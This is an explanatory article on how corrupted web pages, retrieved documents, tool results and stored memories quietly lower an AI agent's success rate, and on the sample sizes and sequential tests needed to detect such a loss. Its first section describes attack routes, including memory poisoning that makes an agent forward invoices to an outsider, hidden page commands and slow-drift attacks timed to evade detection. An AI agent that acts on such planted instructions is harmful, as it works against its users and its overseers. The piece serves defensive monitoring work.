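# Detecting a small, lasting loss in an AI agent's results caused by corrupted inputs: sample sizes, sequential tests and logs

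## How corrupted inputs lower an agent's results without an obvious failure

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a job in several steps. It reads a request, calls tools such as a web browser or a database, reads what they return, and chooses the next step until it can deliver a result. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent and sees its records. A *task* is one complete job, and its *outcome* is the measured result. An outcome may be a success or failure, or an amount, such as the money a purchasing agent gained or lost on an order.

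Much of what an agent reads comes from sources that its operator does not control, and some of it may be false. A *corrupted input* is false or manipulated material that the agent reads while working, whether somebody planted it or it is wrong by accident. An *exposed task* is a task in which the agent read such material. Corrupted inputs sometimes cause obvious failures, as when an agent sends a company's files to a stranger. They can also make the agent fail a little more often than it used to, month after month, with each failure resembling the mistakes it has always made. No single log entry reveals such a loss, so the operator has to compare many outcomes to find it.

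A corrupted input acts through what the agent reads during a task and leaves the model unchanged, unlike poisoned training data, which changes the model before deployment.

### Four routes into a running agent

Web pages are the most open route, since anyone can publish one and a browsing agent takes in whatever it contains. Google DeepMind researchers call web content that exploits this "AI Agent Traps". SecurityWeek's *Google DeepMind Researchers Map Web Attacks Against AI Agents* lists their six classes: content injection (commands in page code that a human visitor never sees), semantic manipulation (wording that skews the agent's reasoning), cognitive state (corruption of long-term memory), behavioural control (explicit commands), systemic traps (which set off failures among many agents at once) and human-in-the-loop traps (which turn the agent against the person overseeing it). Semantic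 manipulation and corrupted memory matter most for a small, lasting loss, because the agent can keep doing its usual work slightly worse.

Retrieved documents are the second route. Many agents search a store of company documents before they answer, and the software adds the best-matching passages to the model's input. The store may contain a false passage because someone uploaded a doctored file or because nobody removed an old one. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, mention a case that requires no attacker, in which a data dictionary (the file that explains a table's columns) still gives an outdated meaning for one column.

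A tool can run without an error and still return a wrong result. In Tao and Yin's main example, a user asks which store had the highest revenue. The correct answer is Store B, with $450,000, but the tool attributes the $450,000 to Store A. The amount and format are right, so the result passes a check that revenue is positive and within a sensible range. Wrong denominators, forgotten filters and faulty unit conversions can also produce wrong results that pass such checks.

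Stored memory is the fourth route, and the one that most easily turns a single exposure into a lasting loss. An agent with memory writes notes when a task ends and retrieves some of them at the start of later tasks. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that misstates a user's preference and asks for copies of outgoing invoices to be sent to an outsider's address. An agent without memory may leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the instruction as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, even when the email is no longer in its context. Memory can also cause problems without an attack. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how notes from harmless tasks affect an agent's behaviour on later, unrelated ones, though it looks at safety rather than the success rate.

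### What a corrupted tool result does to one task

Tao and Yin measured the damage directly by placing a small program, a proxy, between the agent and its tools. The proxy let each tool run on the true data and, in the corrupted condition, altered the result before the agent saw it. The source table stayed intact, so an agent could still find the right answer by going back to it. They ran every task twice with the same question, data and model, once clean and once corrupted.

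The main test used 118 data-analysis tasks with a GPT model. The proxy changed numbers in 58 of them, for instance by scaling a total, and changed meanings in the other 60, such as by swapping the labels of a treatment group and a control group. The results below are for three common agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools. The last column comes from a simple division that assumes runs in which the proxy changed nothing went as well as clean ones.

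| Framework | Success, clean | Success, corrupted | Fall | Share of runs with an altered result | Implied fall per exposed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| smolagents | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| AutoGen | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

A nearly perfect record on clean data gave little protection against corrupted data, and the size of the fall depended heavily on the model and the kind of falsehood. On 34 numerical tasks in LangGraph, success fell from 1.00 to 0.32 for GPT-5.4-mini and from 1.00 to 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over nine combinations of model and framework, success was 0.50 when the proxy scaled a total, 0.65 when it supplied outdated metadata, and 0.96 when it swapped the meanings of two columns. Most agents evidently noticed the swap or did not need those columns. An operator cannot estimate its own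 agent's likely loss from these results.

Running a task a second time helped when the second attempt could get clean data. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks, rerunning the task and keeping the second answer raised success under corruption from 0.89 to 1.00. In that experiment, the proxy altered only the first suitable tool result, so the second attempt could find clean data. A separate control on three public tables varied what the second attempt received. All 48 retries with clean evidence gave the right answer, but no retry did when the proxy corrupted every form of the figure in question.

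The second case matters more for a lasting loss, because a document that stays wrong, or a faulty conversion that nobody has repaired, gives the retry the same false material as the first attempt. Tao and Yin also ran 1,572 trials in which the proxy could corrupt results repeatedly, and they used a scoring program to identify 101 in which the agent made a fresh check and still gave the false answer. An operator who treats such a check as a sign of health would have passed all 101. In 78 of them, every relevant check had returned corrupted data.

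These tasks are small and artificial. The main tables have between 3 and 12 rows, and Tao and Yin state that nobody has tested whether the results carry over to production work or to naturally occurring errors. The scoring is reasonably reliable, since human judges agreed with the program on task success in 192 of 200 cases. The biggest difference from ordinary use is how often the agent meets corrupted inputs. The experiment deliberately altered a result in roughly three-quarters or more of the runs, while a live agent may meet a given false page or bad record only occasionally. If 3% of tasks involve a corrupted input and success on those tasks falls by 33 percentage points, an operator who tracks the overall success rate sees it fall by only about one point.

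### How memory spreads and delays the effect

If an agent has memory, the number of exposed tasks can grow after the attacker has stopped. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, the attacker's only action is to add false text to one tool result. The agent then continues with ordinary tasks in office work, travel, banking and messaging. For these later tasks, the benchmark separately records whether the false text entered memory, whether the agent retrieved it, and whether the agent acted on it. The benchmark has 155 such sequences, the longest of which has 60 tasks.

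The agent sometimes retrieved the original false entry. At other times it retrieved a newer entry that it had written after acting on the original, so deleting the original would no longer have removed the problem. All five memory systems compared were susceptible, to very different degrees. When Yang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the false text for each memory system, attack success rose by about 2% to 31%.

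*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), another laboratory study, tested agents that had already built up five days of ordinary office memories. False content entered memory in 98% of attempts on average, and the agents acted on it in about 60%. Memory systems that rewrite material before saving it let somewhat less through. So a stored falsehood does not ruin every task it could affect, and some of the tasks it does affect will still look fine to a reviewer.

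Root's graduate thesis, *Hub-based memory poisoning*, comes closer to a general loss of quality than these two studies, in which the attacker wants one particular action. Memory systems commonly find relevant notes by turning each text into a list of numbers and picking the notes whose numbers are closest to the question's. Some positions in this number space are close to a great many questions. With Root's method, an attacker can place entries there without knowing what anyone will ask. The agent then keeps retrieving those entries instead of useful notes, and its answers get worse in general.

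Corrupted inputs are harder to detect when their effects are delayed. In an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, a University of Regina computer scientist describes a study of 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory, carried out with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary. The study covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggers (where a planted entry waits for a particular cue) and slow drift (where the agent's behaviour shifts gradually). Evaluations that looked at each step by itself could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers, whose effects appeared only in later interactions. In some sequences, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next, before the attack took effect.

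The article gives no detection rate for any of the four attacks and no figure for lost task success, so it supports the claim that the pattern exists but doesn't show how large the effect is. It advises following an agent over a whole sequence of interactions, which fits well with monitoring outcomes. A count of outcomes kept for weeks could register a delayed effect that a reviewer might miss by inspecting the agent only on the day it reads a false document.

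### Demonstrations and real cases

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from laboratories. Security specialists quoted late in 2026 in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* agreed that the threat was serious, but David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at Conscia, said that attackers were not yet using memory poisoning broadly and that most demonstrations came from researchers. Rob O'Connor of the technology company Insight expected attackers to move towards gradual influence, spread over many interactions to avoid detection, with effects that may stay invisible for weeks or months. His employer sells protection, and no case yet supports his forecast.

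Microsoft (2026) found companies using web links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. When the user clicks, the prompt instructs the assistant to remember the company and recommend it later. Success varied between assistants and changed as their makers altered the products. The motive is ordinary marketing. If the trick works, the assistant recommends one supplier somewhat more often than it should, which few users would report as a fault.

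Laboratory success rates are a poor guide to how often such attempts work. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) re-examined an earlier attack that had planted its content in over 95% of attempts and achieved its aim in 70% under idealised conditions. They found it much less effective when the memory already held legitimate entries. The agents in *When Agents Remember Too Much* also had legitimate memories, but the false content got through almost every time. The attacks differ, so both findings can be right, but a success rate from one set-up does not transfer to another.

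None of these sources gives the share of tasks in which live agents read corrupted material, and none documents a working agent whose success rate dropped slightly and stayed down. This is weak evidence that such drops are rare, because an operator who doesn't count outcomes would not notice one, and an operator who did notice might attribute it to the model. Monitoring is also useful when there is no attacker, because an outdated document or a broken unit conversion lowers the success rate just as a planted document does.

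### Why one failed task proves nothing

An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day and succeeds at 90% of them fails about 100 on an ordinary day. It may misread a request, a website may be down, or the job may be impossible. If corrupted inputs lower the success rate to 89%, about 10 more tasks fail each day, or about 3,650 more a year. An operator who picks one of the day's 110 failures at random has a ten-in-eleven chance of picking one that would have happened anyway.

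A given task fails with probability 0.10 when nothing is wrong and 0.11 when the loss is present. One failure is therefore weak evidence of a loss, since it is only 1.1 times as likely with the loss as without it. A single success is also weak evidence that nothing is wrong. In Tao and Yin's main test, 59% to 67% of runs in the corrupted condition still ended in the right answer.

The operator compares outcomes with a *reference*, the outcome rate that counts as normal, here 90%. The *loss size* is the fall in the average outcome, here one percentage point. For an agent whose outcomes are sums of money, the loss size is an amount per task. If the operator calculates the reference from a period when the corrupted inputs were already at work, it already includes the loss, and later comparisons will show no change. A fall below the reference has many possible causes, such as a new model version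 or a run of harder requests. The comparison can establish that results are worse, but finding the reason takes separate work.

Daily counts also scatter when nothing has changed. This is *chance variation*, and for a success rate it is easy to calculate. If tasks fail independently of one another, the standard deviation of the number of failures in a day, which is the typical distance from the average, is

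√(1,000 × 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 9.5.

On about 95% of healthy days, the agent will have between 82 and 118 failures. The loss adds ten failures a day, which is about one standard deviation. Roughly one healthy day in six has 110 failures or more, so a single day like that is weak evidence of a loss.

Because of this scatter, any alarm rule will sometimes raise a *false alarm*, when nothing has changed, and sometimes miss a real loss. A test's *power* is the probability that it detects a loss of a stated size. If the operator raises an alarm on any day with 120 or more failures, about 2% of healthy days will produce a false alarm, or one every six or seven weeks. The power to detect the one-point loss on a given day is about 17%, so the rule misses it on five days out of six. Lowering the limit to 110 failures raises the power to about 50%, but 16% of healthy days then produce a false alarm. That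 is more than one a week, often enough that staff will soon stop investigating them.

Moving the limit reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, the operator has to base the decision on more than one day's tasks.

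## How many tasks it takes to detect a loss of a given size

Detecting a one-point loss reliably takes more than one day of results from an agent that does 1,000 tasks a day, but far less than a year. The number of tasks needed depends on the size of the loss, how much individual outcomes vary, and how many false alarms and misses the operator will accept. In the simplest case, the operator fixes the number of tasks in advance and compares the average result with the reference once, after the agent has finished them all. An operator who checks every day and stops at the first bad result will get more false alarms than planned and needs a different test.

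### From two error rates to a number of tasks

An average varies less than the individual outcomes it is calculated from. If individual outcomes have variance σ² (the mean squared distance from their average), the average of n independent outcomes has a standard deviation of σ/√n, called its *standard error*. If each outcome is a success or a failure, σ² is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate, so at 90% success σ² is 0.09. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

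The operator next chooses an alarm line below the reference. Averages of many outcomes closely follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, in which 5% of values fall more than 1.645 standard errors below the mean. An alarm line 1.645 standard errors below the reference therefore gives a false alarm in 5% of comparisons. The test is one-sided because only a fall can trigger the alarm.

The same reasoning gives the power. To catch a real loss four times in five, the operator needs the lowered average to land below the line with 80% probability, and for that the true success rate must lie another 0.842 standard errors below the line. The loss must then equal 1.645 + 0.842 = 2.487 standard errors. With δ for the loss size and z for the two distances,

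δ = (z for false alarms + z for power) × σ/√n,

and solving for n gives

n = (z for false alarms + z for power)² × σ²/δ².

*Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026), a paper on trials that switch a change on and off over time, gives a two-sided version of the first line and calls δ the minimum detectable effect. An operator with a fixed number of tasks can use that version to find the smallest loss the test is likely to detect.

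For a one-point loss, the second line gives 2.487² × 0.09/0.01², or about 5,560 tasks. The variance grows from 0.09 to 0.0979 when the success rate falls to 89%, and using each variance where it applies gives a more exact figure of about 5,730. In that many tasks, a healthy agent fails about 573 times on average, and more than 610 times in about 5% of samples. An agent with the loss fails about 630 times on average, and more than 610 times in about 80% of samples.

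Detecting a one-point loss takes about 8,000 tasks if the power is raised to 90%, and about 12,100 if the false alarm rate is also cut to 1%. Halving the loss to be detected adds more tasks than both changes together, because the formula divides by δ² and the number of tasks therefore quadruples.

### The running example at three volumes of work

The table assumes an agent with a 90% success rate, a one-sided false alarm rate of 5% and 80% power. The middle columns show how long the agent must run if the operator already knows the reference rate precisely. The last column is for an operator who must first estimate that rate from an equally large sample.

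| Loss size (points) | Tasks needed, known reference | At 20 tasks a day | At 1,000 a day | At 100,000 a day | Tasks in each of two groups, estimated reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 250 | 13 days | 6 hours | 4 minutes | 540 |
| 2 | 1,470 | 74 days | 1.5 days | 21 minutes | 3,000 |
| 1 | 5,730 | 286 days | 5.7 days | 82 minutes | 11,600 |
| 0.5 | 22,600 | 3.1 years | 23 days | 5.4 hours | 45,500 |
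| 0.1 | 558,000 | 76 years | 1.5 years | 5.6 days | 1,120,000 |

At 20 tasks a day, detecting a one-point loss takes more than nine months, and few operators keep the same model, tools and kind of work for that long. Operators with so few tasks cannot in practice detect a loss of a tenth of a point. The very short times in the second-to-last column hold only if the 100,000 tasks run in a day are independent of each other, which they seldom are.

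Smaller losses also cause more extra failures before anyone can detect them. By the time the operator has counted enough tasks, a five-point loss has caused about 13 extra failures, a one-point loss about 57, and a loss of a tenth of a point about 560. A loss one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many tasks to detect and causes about ten times as many extra failures in the meantime.

The formula also gives the smallest loss an operator can detect in a given period. At 1,000 tasks a day and with 80% power, that is about 2.4 points in a day, 0.9 points in a week, 0.4 points in a month and 0.12 points in a year.

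The number of tasks needed also depends on the agent's normal success rate. A one-point fall from 99% doubles the failure rate, so it takes only about 800 tasks to detect. The same fall from 58% takes about 15,100. An operator shouldn't reuse a sample size calculated for an agent that does harder or easier work.

If the comparison raises no alarm, the operator can rule out only losses well above the detectable size. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment on AI models that edit code. One change of wording appeared to raise a model's result by 27.6 points, but the smallest effect that the comparison could reliably detect was 34.9 points, so the experiment could neither establish nor exclude an effect of 27.6 points. Similarly, an operator who counts 250 tasks and sees nothing unusual has fairly good evidence against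 a five-point loss but almost none against a one-point loss.

### When the operator has to estimate the reference

The calculations so far treat the reference as exactly 90%. In practice the operator calculates it from past tasks, so it has its own standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of language-model tests, gives the standard error of the difference between two separately measured averages as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. With two samples of equal size, the variance of the comparison is roughly double what it would be with an exact reference. Detecting a one-point loss then takes about 11,600 tasks before the suspected change and 11,600 after it, or 23,200 in all.

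Most of these extra tasks are unnecessary for an agent that has run for a long time. If the reference sample is ten times the size of the current one, the operator needs only about 10% more current tasks than with an exactly known reference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, calculates how many items are needed to detect a given gap between two samples at 80% power, and can fall back on simulation when the two sets of results are linked.

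A small reference sample limits how small a loss the operator can detect. Suppose the operator measured normal performance for one week, on 7,000 tasks. Detecting a one-point loss then takes about 30,000 current tasks, or a month instead of six days. Collecting more current tasks doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the first week's measurement, so a loss of less than about 0.9 points remains undetectable at the chosen error rates, however many current tasks the operator collects.

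Using a year of history gives a more precise estimate of the baseline rate, but that rate may no longer be the right comparison, because older tasks may have been easier or run on a different model version. There is no general formula for how much history to use, since it depends on how much the agent and its work have changed.

### Dilution by unexposed tasks

The overall loss is the share of tasks exposed to corrupted inputs multiplied by the fall in success on those tasks, so unexposed tasks dilute the effect. Tao and Yin measured a 32-point fall with LangGraph. If 2% of tasks are exposed and their success falls by that much, the overall success rate drops by 0.64 points, from 90% to 89.36%.

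Detecting that loss takes about 14,000 tasks, or two weeks at 1,000 a day. Only about 280 of those tasks are exposed, and they produce about 89 extra failures out of nearly 1,500 in total. If the success rate on exposed tasks fell by 37 points, as implied for LangGraph runs in which the proxy actually altered something, about 10,400 tasks would be enough.

The share of exposed tasks usually matters more because it can vary over a much wider range. With the same 32-point fall, an operator needs about 590 tasks if 10% are exposed, 55,000 if 1% are, and 5.4 million if 0.1% are. At 1,000 tasks a day, running 5.4 million tasks would take almost 15 years.

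A patient attacker has an advantage. Halving the share of exposed tasks halves the daily harm but makes detection take about four times as long, so the total harm done before detection roughly doubles.

An operator who could pick out the exposed tasks would see 58% of them succeed, and would need only about a dozen to detect the drop from the 90% reference. This is why it helps to analyse outcomes by source. The overall average is the right measure to watch when nobody knows which source to suspect, but using it to find a fault in a rarely used source takes many more tasks.

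### Outcomes measured in money

The variance of a success-or-failure result is at most 0.25, but the variance of an amount of money has no such limit, and a few rare, large outcomes can account for most of it.

If a purchasing agent's gain per order has a standard deviation of $20, the variance σ² is 400 in squared dollars. To detect an average loss of $1 per order, the operator needs 6.18 × 400/1², or about 2,500 orders. If one order in 1,000 also brings an additional gain or loss of $2,000, with equal probability, the average stays the same, but the variance rises by 0.001 × 2,000² = 4,000, to 4,400. The operator then needs about 27,200 orders to detect the same $1 loss, eleven times as many.

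Rare large outcomes also make it easy to underestimate the number of orders needed. A sample of 1,000 orders has a 37% chance of containing none of them. An operator who estimated σ² from such a sample would plan for 2,500 orders and have far less power than intended. It is safer to estimate the variance over a period long enough to include many large outcomes, and to treat the estimate as provisional if it depends on only two or three.

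When tasks can earn partial credit between 0 and 1, by contrast, the formula p(1 − p) generally overstates the variance, because such marks are less spread out than zeros and ones. Miller found this mistake in the technical report for the Llama 3 models, which applied the success-or-failure formula to fractional scores and so tended to overstate the uncertainty. For any outcome other than success or failure, the operator should calculate the variance directly from the recorded values.

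### Tasks that succeed or fail together

The formula assumes that tasks are independent. Live tasks often share a customer, template, website or document, so whatever makes one fail tends to make the others fail too. A hundred tasks that depend on the same broken website provide much less evidence about the agent than a hundred unrelated tasks.

There is a standard correction for this. Suppose tasks come in groups of m, and any two outcomes in a group have correlation ρ, which is 0 for unrelated outcomes and 1 for outcomes that always agree. The total for one group then has variance

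m × σ² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

If the results in a group of m tasks are correlated, the operator multiplies the required number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two results in the group. The variance of the group's total is larger by this factor than the m × σ² it would be without correlation, where σ² is the variance of one result. When ρ is 1, the factor equals m and each group counts as a single task. In groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so detecting a one-point loss takes about 11,200 tasks instead of 5,730.

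The correction can be large in real test data. *AMEL* (2026), which studies how accumulated messages affect the judgements of language models, has 8,387 observations on 63 items, or about 133 per item. The correlation within an item was only 0.066, but with so many observations per item, the data were equivalent to about 870 independent observations.

Miller compared the ordinary standard error with one that accounts for groups of related questions on three tests. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, the corrected error was 3.05 times as large. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which poses the same mathematics problems in several languages, and 1.10 times as large on the reading test RACE-H. The number of tasks needed for a given precision grows with the square of this ratio, so DROP needs more than nine times as many questions as the ordinary standard error implies.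 These tests show how widely the ratio can vary, but they don't provide a value to use for production work.

Repeated runs of the same task are the clearest example of grouped results. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* planned two runs of each of 36 tasks, giving 72 pairs of results per model, but its statistical power still depended on the number of tasks. In the main experiment, the smallest detectable difference in correctness ranged from 3 to 21 points, depending on the model.

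The largest group in an operator's records may be all the tasks from one day. A slow database or an overloaded model server affects everything the agent does that day. If such shared causes move the true daily success rate up and down by about one percentage point, the correlation between tasks on the same day is about 0.001. Even this small correlation makes the factor 2.0 when the agent runs 1,000 tasks a day, so the one-point loss takes about 11 days to detect instead of six.

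For an agent with 100,000 tasks a day, the same correlation gives a factor of 101, which turns the 82 minutes in the table into almost six days. One day can't provide more information than about 1,000 independent tasks, the inverse of the correlation, however many tasks the agent handles. A busy operator is therefore often limited by the number of days observed, and gains less from high volume than the simple formula implies. Even six days is optimistic, as *Powerful Switchback Experiments* warns that with few groups (here, days), the normal distribution's z values are too low and analysts typically use larger ones.

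An operator can estimate the factor from past records without knowing its causes. If tasks were independent, the daily number of failures in the running example would have a standard deviation of 9.5. If the standard deviation in records from a healthy period is 13.4, the variance is twice what it would be for independent tasks, and the operator should double the number of tasks. Growth in the workload or a weekly cycle will also inflate the variance, so it makes sense to compare similar days.

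### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

Few operators publish their success rates, but MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the model companies, publishes results from daily tests of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab gives the agent 50 tasks a day from a selected part of SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software problems, and also combines the results by week and by month. It runs the tasks through the same command-line program that customers use. MarginLab started the project after Anthropic reported in September 2025 that faults had lowered the quality of its models' answers.

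In late January 2026, the tracker reported a success rate of 54% over 655 runs, compared with a reference rate of 58%, and marked the drop as statistically significant. A Hacker News discussion soon drew hundreds of comments, and many users took the result as confirmation that the agent had become worse.

The reported fall of 4 points only just crossed MarginLab's alarm threshold. MarginLab treats each run as an independent success or failure and uses a two-sided test at the 5% level, so the threshold is 1.96 standard errors below the reference. At 58% success, a single run has a variance of 0.2436, so the standard error over 655 runs is 1.93 points and the threshold is 3.8 points below the reference. If the rounded percentages are exact, the agent succeeded in 354 runs, and two more successes would have prevented the alarm.

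If the true success rate had dropped to 54%, a test of 655 runs would also have had only about a 54% chance of detecting the loss. For 80% power, the tracker would have needed about 1,200 runs, or 24 days at the stated pace.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that the 58% reference rate is exact. If MarginLab had estimated that rate from another 655 runs, only a fall of more than 5.4 points would have been significant. A 4-point fall would be significant only if the reference came from about 6,500 earlier runs, which would take more than four months at 50 a day. One critic in the discussion objected that the test appeared to allow for chance in only one of the two rates. Another asked why the chosen level was a suitable reference.

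MarginLab's 4-point fall would be more convincing if the 50 tasks are the same every day. The success-or-failure formula then overstates the chance variation, because it includes variation from drawing harder or easier tasks. In Miller's example, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, that source accounts for a third of the variance. Removing it would lower the threshold for 655 runs from 3.8 to about 3.1 points. But if the reference were itself estimated from 655 runs, the threshold would still be 4.4 points, which is larger than the fall. A fixed set also limits the conclusion to those 50 tasks, which may not resemble what most customers ask for.

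Most of the criticism concerned the daily figure. One commenter on frontpage called its threshold of ±14 points meaningless and wanted the monthly figure shown by default. A co-author of SWE-bench, the older coding benchmark, recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the scores. He said much of the variation could come from accidents such as overloaded servers. Others replied that overloaded servers affect customers too, so a tracker ought to register them.

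Both sides have a point, and the correction for similar tasks helps show where each is right. A slowdown that hits all 50 runs on one afternoon is a real loss for that afternoon, but it is weak evidence of a lasting one. Adding runs at the same hour would do little to average out the slowdown, so it would help more to spread them across the day, as the co-author's advice implies.

*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the thresholds published later for the Opus 4.6 model: ±13.8 points for 50 runs, ±4.8 for 350 and ±2.3 for 1,400. If all three came from the simple formula at one success rate, a threshold of ±13.8 for 50 runs would imply ±5.2 for 350 and ±2.6 for 1,400. The weekly (350-run) and monthly (1,400-run) thresholds are therefore somewhat tighter than independent runs would justify, unless MarginLab used a different method for them. A difference of that size could decide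 whether a fall as close to the threshold as January's crosses it.

A member of the Claude Code team wrote in the discussion that Anthropic had introduced a fault in the software around the model on 26 January and rolled it back on 28 January. At most 150 test runs took place over those three days. The 4-point fall amounts to about 26 extra failures, so the fault would have had to lower success on those runs by about 17 points to explain all of it. That is possible, but the monthly average can't distinguish it from a smaller, longer loss or from bad luck.

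Money is the main obstacle to a larger sample. MarginLab's developer estimated that 50 runs a day would cost $100 to $150 at Anthropic's usage-based prices, and said the team used a $200-a-month subscription instead. He agreed that the daily intervals were too wide to be very useful and hoped to run more tasks. At $2 to $3 a run, the co-author's proposal would cost between $3,000 and $9,000 a day. With the running example's 5% one-sided test and 80% power, detecting a one-point loss from a known 58% reference would take about 15,100 runs and cost $30,000 to $45,000.

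An operator that tracks the outcomes of its agent's work for customers doesn't have to pay for these runs, because customers already request the tasks. It pays only to find out whether each task succeeded. But the set of tasks is no longer fixed, so the operator has to allow for changes in what customers ask for.

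## Tests that can be read every day

The figure of 5,730 tasks assumes that the test is run once, after the last task. An operator who sees a new failure count every morning will want to act sooner if the count is bad, but repeating the ordinary test each day quickly raises the chance of a false alarm.

### Why daily looks multiply false alarms

Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when doctors compare two equally good treatments and repeat a two-sided 5% test on all the results so far. The chance is 19% with 10 equally spaced looks, 37% with 100 and 53% with 1,000, and it approaches certainty if the looks never end. Results were broadly similar for other kinds of outcome and other patterns of testing, so an agent's failure count should behave similarly.

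When an operator repeats a test as data accumulates, successive tests share most of their data, so the chance of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with independent tests. If the operator instead tests each day's 1,000 tasks separately, ten tests at the 5% level give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰), and a hundred give more than 99%.

Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, who work at Netflix, had watched developers there rerun ordinary tests in the hope of catching faults early. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), they simulated the extreme case, running two such tests after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. They did this for 100 pairs of data streams, with no underlying difference between the two streams in each pair. One test raised a false alarm in 64 of the 100 runs and the other in 57.

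Pocock's method sets the number of looks in advance and uses a stricter significance level at each one. For an overall false alarm rate of 5%, ten looks need a level of about 1.06% each, and twenty need 0.75%. A ten-look plan suits an operator who reviews an agent once a week for ten weeks, but not one who wants to watch a dashboard, because an eleventh look would push the false alarm rate above 5%.

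Forbidding extra looks at the data rarely works either. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. They prefer to give people *sequential tests*, which stay valid however often people check the results.

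### Wald's test, step by step

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). The test adds up the evidence for one stated failure rate against another until the total crosses a limit. For the running example, it works as follows.

1. The operator states two failure rates, 10% for normal operation and 11% for the loss.
2. Each outcome gets a score, the logarithm of its probability at 11% divided by its probability at 10%. A failure scores ln(0.11/0.10) = 0.0953 and a success scores ln(0.89/0.90) = −0.0112.
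3. The operator chooses a false alarm probability α and a probability β of missing the loss. The upper limit is ln((1 − β)/α) and the lower limit is ln(β/(1 − α)). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.20, they are about 2.77 and −1.56.
4. After every task, the operator adds the new score to the total. A total of 2.77 or more raises the alarm, and a total of −1.56 or less ends the test with the conclusion that the one-point loss is absent. Between the limits, the test goes on.

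A failure raises the total about 8.5 times as much as a success lowers it. A healthy agent has nine successes for every failure, so its total falls by about 0.52 on a typical day of 1,000 tasks. At 11% failures, there are about eight successes for every failure, and the total rises by about 0.54 a day.

The operator can also run the test by counting failures. The test raises an alarm when the number of failures is more than about 26 above 10.49% of the tasks so far, and it ends without an alarm when the number is about 15 below. After 3,000 tasks, 341 failures raise the alarm and 300 or fewer end the test.

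The average length of the test is the average final total divided by the average score per task. *Optimal curtailed designs for single arm phase II clinical trials* (2019) gives this calculation for any success-or-failure outcome. If the loss is present, the test ends at the upper limit (2.77) 80% of the time and at the lower limit (−1.56) 20% of the time, so the average final total is 0.8 × 2.77 − 0.2 × 1.56, or about 1.91. Each task adds 0.00054 on average, so the test takes about 3,500 tasks on average. If nothing is wrong, the same calculation gives about 2,600. The fixed test needs about 5,700 in both cases.

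Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer tasks on average at either stated rate. The usual limits fall slightly short of that ideal because the total normally jumps past a limit instead of landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, note that the real false alarm rate can therefore reach α/(1 − β), or 6.25% here. The inaccuracy is small in this example because the jump past the upper limit is less than one failure's score. An operator who wants a guarantee can use ln(1/α) = 3.00 and ln β = −1.61 as limits, which makes the test slightly longer.

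### When the true loss differs from the assumed one

The averages of 3,500 and 2,600 tasks hold only if the failure rate is exactly 11% or exactly 10%. If the loss is half a point, the scores of failures and successes almost cancel out, so the total stays between the limits until random variation moves it past one of them. The test then takes about 4,100 tasks on average and raises the alarm in only about 36% of cases. One such test in a hundred takes more than about 17,000 tasks, three times the length of the fixed test.

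Stricter error rates make this worse. *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem* (2021) finds that, for success-or-failure data with a true rate between the two stated rates, the SPRT's efficiency drops to about 0.7 or 0.8 of the fixed test's when both error rates are low. In an example from Fauß and Poor's *Fading Boundaries* (2020), a coin lands heads with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and the test must tell which with an error rate of about one in 10,000. At either of those probabilities, the SPRT needs about a third as many flips as a fixed test. If the coin is fair, the SPRT needs about four more flips than the fixed test on average, and sometimes far more.

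The usual remedy, which Wald proposed, is to set a maximum number of tasks. According to Fauß and Poor, the limits can stay practically unchanged unless the maximum is very tight. In the running example, a maximum of 12,000 tasks would cut short about 4% of tests even with a half-point loss. Statisticians have also designed tests that minimize the worst average length, but a maximum is much easier to explain to the people who run the test, and the gain from these designs can be modest. In a comparison of rates of 0.3 and 0.5, *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports a worst average of 45.2 observations for such a test and 50.8 for a properly calibrated SPRT.

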